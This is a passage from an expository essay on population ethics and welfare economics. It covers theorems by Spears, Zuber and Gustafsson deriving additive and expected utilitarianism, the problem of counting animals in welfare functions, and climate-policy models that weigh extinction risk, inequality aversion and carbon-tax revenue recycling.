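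In a second theorem, Spears and Zuber show that, given some basic conditions, a rule must be additive if it meets two requirements. The first is that adding a person who is certain to exist, and has the same utility in every outcome, never changes a ranking. The second is neutrality about risks to population size, so that ten billion lives are as good as an even chance of five or fifteen billion equally good ones. EEDE meets the second requirement but not the first, so adding an unaffected person can change its rankings. Additive rules can't be averse to large risks to population size, and they ignore how newcomers change inequality. Spears and Zuber acknowledge that some readers will see both as drawbacks.

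### From dominance to expected utilitarianism

Those theorems assume that society should maximise an expected value. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, derive that as well. They use two main premises:

- **Social dominance:** if one policy's outcome is at least as good as another's in every state, and better in one, the policy is better.
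- **Individual dominance:** suppose the planner can rearrange one policy's states, in the same way for everyone who is certain to exist, so that each of them does at least as well in every state as under another policy. If people who might not exist are unaffected, the first policy is at least as good, and it is better if someone certain to exist does better in some state.

Individual dominance does not directly settle the coin-toss case, because turning the shared gamble into the split one means swapping heads and tails for Bob but not for Ann, so the change is not made "in the same way for everyone".

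The remaining premises apply only to outcomes that involve no risk. The ranking of those outcomes must be complete, impartial and continuous, and there must be a level *c* such that adding someone at *c* makes an outcome neither better nor worse when everyone else is also at *c*.

The proof first shows that bystanders can't affect a ranking. Suppose Carol exists only on heads and Dan only on tails, while Ann and Bob exist either way and receive these utilities:

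| | Heads (Carol exists) | Tails (Dan exists) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Policy 2 | 4, 18 | 10, 10 |
| Policy 3 | 10, 10 | 4, 18 |

Suppose that (10, 10) is better when Carol exists but (4, 18) is better when Dan does. By social dominance, policy 1 is better than policy 2, and policy 3 is better than policy 1, so policy 3 is better than policy 2. But policies 2 and 3 differ only by a swap of heads and tails for both Ann and Bob, which affects neither Carol nor Dan. Individual dominance therefore makes the two policies equally good, which is a contradiction.

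A similar swap shows that adding someone at *c* makes no difference in any population. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu then implies that the planner must rank certain outcomes by adding up a value for each person, measured from the critical level.

The last step brings in risk. Let *c* be 5, and suppose Ann exists only on heads, at 10, and Bob only on tails, at 8. Adding Bob on heads at 5 makes no difference. Bob is now certain to exist, so individual dominance allows the planner to swap his results, giving him 8 on heads and 5 on tails. Since a life at 5 adds no value, all the value is now on heads, where the planner can add it up. The same procedure works for any gamble with equally likely states, so the planner must add up value across states as well as people, which amounts to maximising expected total value. If the probabilities are unequal fractions, the planner can divide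 the states into equally likely parts.

EEDE meets every premise except individual dominance. In an example that Gustafsson and Spears first used against average utilitarianism, Ann exists only if a coin lands heads, and she then has 1 under either policy. The first policy gives Bob 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and the second gives him 9 on heads and 1 on tails. Bob's chances are better under the second policy, and Ann is unaffected. But with square roots, EEDE gives the first policy 4 and the second 2.5, because Bob's 9 comes in the state where Ann has only 1.

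This is a strong case against EEDE, since the first policy worsens Bob's prospects to achieve an equality that does not benefit Ann. But individual dominance is less neutral than it looks. Someone who favours the shared gamble already cares whether one person's good luck coincides with another's bad luck, and has little reason to stop caring when one of them might not exist. Gustafsson and colleagues accept that readers can take such a proof as either an argument for the rule or a warning about it. Zuber is still exploring other rules. His April 2026 CV lists *Leximin for risk*, an unfinished paper with the economist Susumu Cato.

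### Counting animals

The same CV lists *Separable Social Welfare Evaluation for Multi-Species Populations*, written with Budolfson and Spears, as work in progress. The three propose rules for including animals in social welfare functions, which almost always leave them out. One of their conditions requires separability only between species, which is weaker than separability between individuals.

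Most human decisions don't affect most sentient beings. Yet under a non-separable rule, a planner choosing a pension reform might need to know how many fish and insects there are and how well they live, which nobody knows. The well-being in a good life may also differ greatly between species. If ten people each have a well-being level of 100, adding a flourishing mouse with a level of 2 lowers the EEDE score from 100 to 85, as though the mouse's existence were a serious loss.

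Large numbers of unaffected animals would also remove most of what makes EEDE distinctive. With only Ann and Bob, the planner would give up a bonus of almost 0.125 each to have the shared gamble. With a thousand unaffected animals at 1, the planner would give up less than a millionth. Tarsney and Thomas show more generally that many non-additive rules agree with additive ones when the unaffected population is large enough. A defender of EEDE must therefore either justify leaving most animals out of the calculation or accept that concern for equality in outcomes will rarely change a decision.

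One possible reply is to judge each group separately and add up the results. Tarsney, Michael Geruso and Spears criticise a view of this kind in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, a paper on the research page of the Population Wellbeing Initiative (PWI) at the University of Texas at Austin. The view adds up the average well-being of different groups, and it can rank an outcome higher even when the same people exist and all of them are worse off. That can happen only if people move between groups. Individuals don't change species, so this objection doesn't apply to treating species separately. Their other objection still applies, because unaffected members of the same species can seem just as irrelevant as members of other species. Whether to help one flock of birds would still depend on how birds on another continent are doing.

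## Climate policy when extinction is possible

Economists usually treat climate policy as a choice about when to consume. If people today give up some consumption to cut emissions, people later will suffer less damage. A planner who dislikes inequality will ask little of the present generation if later ones will be richer anyway. This issue also arose in the dispute between Nordhaus and Stern.

When extinction is possible, a planner has to weigh consumption today against the chance that later generations will exist at all. To do this, the planner needs an estimate of the **hazard rate**, the probability that humanity goes extinct in a given period if it has survived until then. The planner also needs a view on how much it matters that more people come to exist.

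### Aversion to catastrophe

Bommier and Zuber's 2008 paper derives a rule that treats all generations equally but lets the planner dislike risks to the whole of history. Suppose every generation has a well-being of 1, and the choice is between 100 generations for sure and an even chance of 50 or 150. If the planner adds up well-being, the two are equally good. Bommier and Zuber's rule first transforms the total *S* into

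(1 − e^(−εS)) / ε

where ε measures aversion to risk over the total. With ε at 0.01, the sure option scores 63.2 and the gamble 58.5.

This leads the planner to discount future well-being without giving any generation less weight because of its date. Early generations exist even if history is short, in which case total well-being is low and a small increase matters a lot. Later generations exist only if history is long, and by then the total is already high. If well-being is constant at *u* a year and the hazard rate is μ, the planner discounts at a rate of μ + εu. The second term doesn't shrink with μ, so discounting can be substantial even if the probability of extinction is tiny.

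In *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014) compared this planner with a standard one, who adds up well-being and discounts it at 1.5% a year, the rate Nordhaus uses. They chose ε so that both planners would settle on the same interest rate, consumption and capital in an economy where pollution has no effect on the risk of collapse, so we can't tell from the interest rate in such an economy which planner is the better model.

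The two planners nevertheless put very different values on survival. If consumption is constant and the hazard rate is 0.001% a year, the whole future is worth about 67 years of present well-being to the standard planner. The risk-averse planner would give up about 1,500 times as much consumption as the standard planner for the same small cut in the hazard rate. That is as much as someone who doesn't discount well-being at all would give up.

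In their simulations, a collapse permanently cuts consumption by 85%. Tripling atmospheric carbon from its pre-industrial level raises the annual risk of collapse by 0.01 percentage points in a low-risk case and 1 percentage point in a high-risk case. In the low-risk case, the standard planner never pays for cleaner technology, while the risk-averse planner keeps atmospheric carbon below twice the pre-industrial level. In the high-risk case, the risk-averse planner immediately spends about 40% of output on cutting emissions. The standard planner in the high-risk case behaves much like the risk-averse planner in the low-risk case, so switching from the standard rule to the risk-averse one has about the same effect as multiplying the risk by 100.

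Much of that gap comes from the standard planner's 1.5% rate. When Bommier and colleagues lowered it to 0.1%, as in Stern's work, and recalibrated ε to match, the standard planner's policy moved towards the risk-averse planner's and nearly coincided with it. The published version, *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2015), concludes that a fairly high discount rate may be compatible with large cuts in emissions.

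They don't claim that the risk-averse planner is right. Such a planner may accept lower expected well-being for individuals to reduce the risk to the total. Anyone who favours the shared gamble between Ann and Bob is inclined against that trade-off.

### From a carbon budget to a ranking

Zuber's later climate work with Méjean, Pottier and Fleurbaey drops ε and makes the value of population size explicit. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (2017, revised 2020) compares three climate policies, and *When opposites attract* (2019 draft) compares 250 policies.

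Each policy in the draft is a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity may emit between 2015 and 2250. A small climate-economy model turns the budget into paths for consumption and temperature. The temperature then sets the hazard rate. Once warming *T* exceeds 1°C, the hazard rate is

p(T) = p₀ + b·(T − 1)

Here p₀ is the risk of extinction from other causes, set at 0.1% a year, and *b* is the added risk per degree. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century. If *b* is also 0.1% and warming stays at 3°C, the total risk is 0.3% a year and the chance falls to about 74%.

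The last step is to rank the policies by

W = Σ P(t) · N(t)^α · A(t)

where P(t) is the probability that generation *t* is the last, N(t) is the number of people who have lived by then, counting from the start of the model, and A(t) is their average well-being. Someone who consumes *c* has a well-being of

c^(1−η)/(1−η) − c̄^(1−η)/(1−η)

which is zero at the threshold c̄. The parameter η is inequality aversion, and the higher it is, the less extra consumption counts for people who are already rich.

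The weight on population size is α, which Méjean and colleagues write as β. When α is 1, the rule is total utilitarianism, and when it is 0, the rule is average utilitarianism. For values in between, the rule is a form of number-dampened utilitarianism, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed in 1989. With α at 0.5, doubling the population at the same average well-being multiplies the score by 1.41 instead of 2.

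Dampening the numbers in this way doesn't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but it does require a larger population of people with low well-being to reach it. With α at 0.5, the number of people with a well-being of 1 needed to outrank ten billion people at 100 is a hundred times what it is under total utilitarianism. Setting α between 0 and 1 also brings back some aversion to catastrophe. If each generation is one person with a well-being of 1, the sure 100 generations score 10 when α is 0.5, and the even chance of 50 or 150 scores about 9.7.

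### Discounting without time preference

The formula does not give a generation less weight just because it comes later. Under total utilitarianism, a generation's weight is the probability that it will exist. In the example above, people a century from now get a weight of 0.90 if climate change adds no extinction risk and 0.74 at 3°C of warming, which is the same as discounting well-being at 0.1% and 0.3% a year, respectively.

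A lower α makes the discounting steeper. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity lasts for one generation or for two of equal size. Under total utilitarianism, the second generation gets half the weight of the first. Under average utilitarianism it gets only a third, because the first generation makes up the whole average if it is the only one, while each makes up half if there are two.

For consumption, the planner must also allow for growth. If δ is the rate that comes from the risk of extinction and *g* is the growth rate of consumption, the full discount rate ρ satisfies

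1 + ρ = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η

With δ at 0.1%, growth at 2% and η at 2, the discount rate is 4.1% a year, nearly all of it from growth. This is why a high η normally favours delay.

### The best policy

The 2017 paper compares business as usual with limits of 3°C and 2°C. The table shows which of the three is best when climate damage also reduces consumption. In the last three rows, each degree above 1°C adds one in a million to the yearly hazard rate.

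| | η of 0.5 or 1 | η from 1.5 to 2.5 | η from 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added risk, whatever α is | 2°C | 3°C | business as usual |
| Added risk, α = 0 | 2°C | 3°C | business as usual |
| Added risk, α = 0.1 | 2°C | 3°C | 2°C |
| Added risk, α = 1 | 2°C | 2°C | 2°C |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that even a small weight on population size makes planners who are very averse to inequality switch from no climate policy to the strictest one. Méjean and colleagues had to simulate 10,000 years to get reliable rankings. Humanity has a good chance of surviving beyond the end of a shorter simulation, so leaving out the later years can wrongly make business as usual look best.

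The 250 carbon budgets in the 2019 draft range from 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (GtCO2), which would limit warming to 1.5°C, to 5,800 GtCO2, which would take it above 6°C. If climate change adds no risk of extinction, the best budget allows at least 3°C of warming whenever η is 1.7 or more. An added extinction risk of one in ten million a year for each degree of warming is enough to change this. With η at 2.5 and α at 0.5, the best budget falls from 4,600 to 2,800 GtCO2. With η at 3, the best budget is 5,000 GtCO2 under average utilitarianism but less than 1,600 GtCO2 under total utilitarianism, which would keep warming close to 2°C. Unless α is near 0, tight budgets are better when η is either low (close to 1) or high (above 3).

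If warming stays at 3°C, it shortens humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to 999.8, a loss of about ten weeks. Such a small risk matters, surprisingly, because of how η affects the value of a life relative to money.

This example assumes total utilitarianism, with people today consuming ten times the threshold c̄ and future people consuming ten times as much as people today. When η is 1, a euro of avoided damage to a future person counts as much as 10 cents today, and a year of that person's life counts as much as 4.6 years of one person's consumption today. When η is 4, the euro counts as much as only a hundredth of a cent, but the year of life is worth 333 years of consumption. A planner therefore cuts emissions largely to prevent damage when η is low, and largely to keep humanity alive when η is high. At intermediate values, each motive is weaker than at the extreme where it dominates.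 Even so, at an η of 2.5 a year of life is worth 21 years of consumption, so losing those ten weeks is about as bad as losing four years of the world's present consumption.

Under average utilitarianism, survival is valuable only because later generations raise average welfare. At a high η, their extra wealth hardly raises that average, so the second motive largely disappears.

If each degree of warming adds a much higher risk, between 0.1% and 1% a year, the draft's best budget is 400 GtCO2 for every combination of η and α. But at 10% per degree, the best policy allows more emissions again. Even if warming stopped at 1.5°C, the hazard rate would be about 5% a year and humanity would have roughly a one in 200 chance of surviving a century, so the planner would have little reason to restrict present consumption.

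*Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the draft, replaces extinction with a sharp fall in population and consumption per person. The draft's budgets may not hold in that model, but its main result does. Stringent policies are best at both low and high η, and a greater weight on population size makes the best budget smaller.

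Méjean and colleagues suggest that people with opposite views on inequality could form a coalition for immediate climate action. That seems right for the two extremes, but people with moderate views, who may well be more numerous, would want a looser budget if the added risk is very small.

### Hazard rates that no data can settle

The main weakness of this work is that no data can determine *b*, because nobody has observed a human extinction. Méjean and colleagues call their calibration "illustrative and tentative" and treat the probabilities as informed judgements. They therefore try every value they can't reasonably exclude. The highest is 10% per degree a year, because anything above that would make extinction certain before warming reached 11°C, and they don't think anyone can be sure of that. The lowest is one in ten million, which even at 10°C of warming would lower the chance of surviving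 a century only from 90.479% to 90.471%.

Testing a range of values for the added risk is a good answer to the charge of picking a convenient number, since a tighter budget is better over nearly the whole range. It is less useful for choosing a target. For the planner with η at 2.5 and α at 0.5, the best budget falls from 2,800 GtCO2 at the bottom of the range to 400 once the added risk reaches 0.1%. The lower limit is also an assumption. Méjean and colleagues accept that one may consider extinction through climate change highly unlikely, and the effect disappears as *b* approaches zero.

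The baseline risk is no easier to measure. The 0.1% comes from the Stern Review, which used it as a discount rate to account for possible extinction. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber used a baseline of 0.001% for the risk of collapse in their own climate model. If the annual risk stayed constant, humanity could expect to last another 1,000 years at 0.1% and 100,000 at 0.001%. Under total utilitarianism, the same cut in one year's risk would therefore protect a hundred times as much future at the lower rate.

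The threshold c̄ also matters a great deal, and choosing it is an ethical judgement that data can't settle either. In the example with η at 4, the 333 years fall to 9 if people today consume three times the threshold instead of ten times. The case for strict policy at a high η is then much weaker.

The hazard rate in the model depends only on temperature. A richer society might be better at surviving a climate disaster, in which case slowing growth to cut emissions would itself carry some risk. Méjean and colleagues leave out this possibility and anything else that might reduce the effect of warming on the risk of extinction.

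### Inequality among the living

The extinction models give everyone in a generation the same consumption, so they can't show who pays for climate policy today. A carbon tax often takes a larger share of income from the poor, so a planner who dislikes inequality might hesitate to impose one. *Climate action with revenue recycling has benefits for poverty, inequality and well-being* (Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues, 2021), co-written by Zuber, Fleurbaey and Spears, examines what happens if governments return the revenue to everyone in equal amounts. It uses the Nested Inequalities Climate Economy model (NICE), which represents inequality within regions as well as between them.

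An example shows why the refund matters. Suppose a household that spends €10,000 a year pays €300 in carbon tax, and one that spends €90,000 pays €1,700. The tax takes 3% of the poorer household's spending and 1.9% of the richer one's. If each then receives half of the €2,000 raised, the poorer household ends up 7% better off and the richer one 0.8% worse off.

Budolfson and colleagues found that if carbon tax revenue is refunded equally to everyone, meeting a 2°C target can immediately reduce poverty and inequality and raise well-being, before the climate benefits arrive. Earlier estimates of the best climate policy did not account for such refunds, so they usually implied that early action would come at some cost to the poor.

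They also calculated the best policy when the planner weighs all costs and benefits. It starts with steep cuts in emissions and then approaches full decarbonisation more slowly, partly to keep money coming in for the refunds. A carbon tax eventually raises less as emissions fall. A tax of €50 a tonne on 40 billion tonnes raises €2,000 billion, but a tax of €200 raises only €1,000 billion if emissions have fallen to 5 billion tonnes. This is a reason to tolerate some emissions only if the government has no better way to pay for redistribution, such as an income tax.

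Rutgers' news item about the study, *Climate action can lessen poverty and inequality worldwide*, lists governments' capacity to pay the refunds among the concerns about feasibility. It leaves to future research how the tax would affect households that have the same income but buy different things.

*Within-country inequality and the shaping of a just global climate policy* (2025), by Young-Brun, Dennig and colleagues including Méjean and Zuber, examines transfers between countries as well as inequality within them. They study a "loss and damage" mechanism, under which rich countries use carbon revenue to compensate poorer ones for harm from climate change. They found that it would bring large welfare gains in vulnerable countries and, in the medium term, need only a modest share of the world's carbon revenue. The poorest households in every country could benefit, especially if governments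 also redistribute some of the money at home.

This last condition matters politically as well as ethically, because rich countries would be sending part of their revenue abroad. In *How climate policy can be made socially just and enforceable worldwide*, a news item from the Potsdam climate research institute PIK, Young-Brun suggests that improving the position of the poorer half of the population, even in rich countries, could make climate policy easier to accept.
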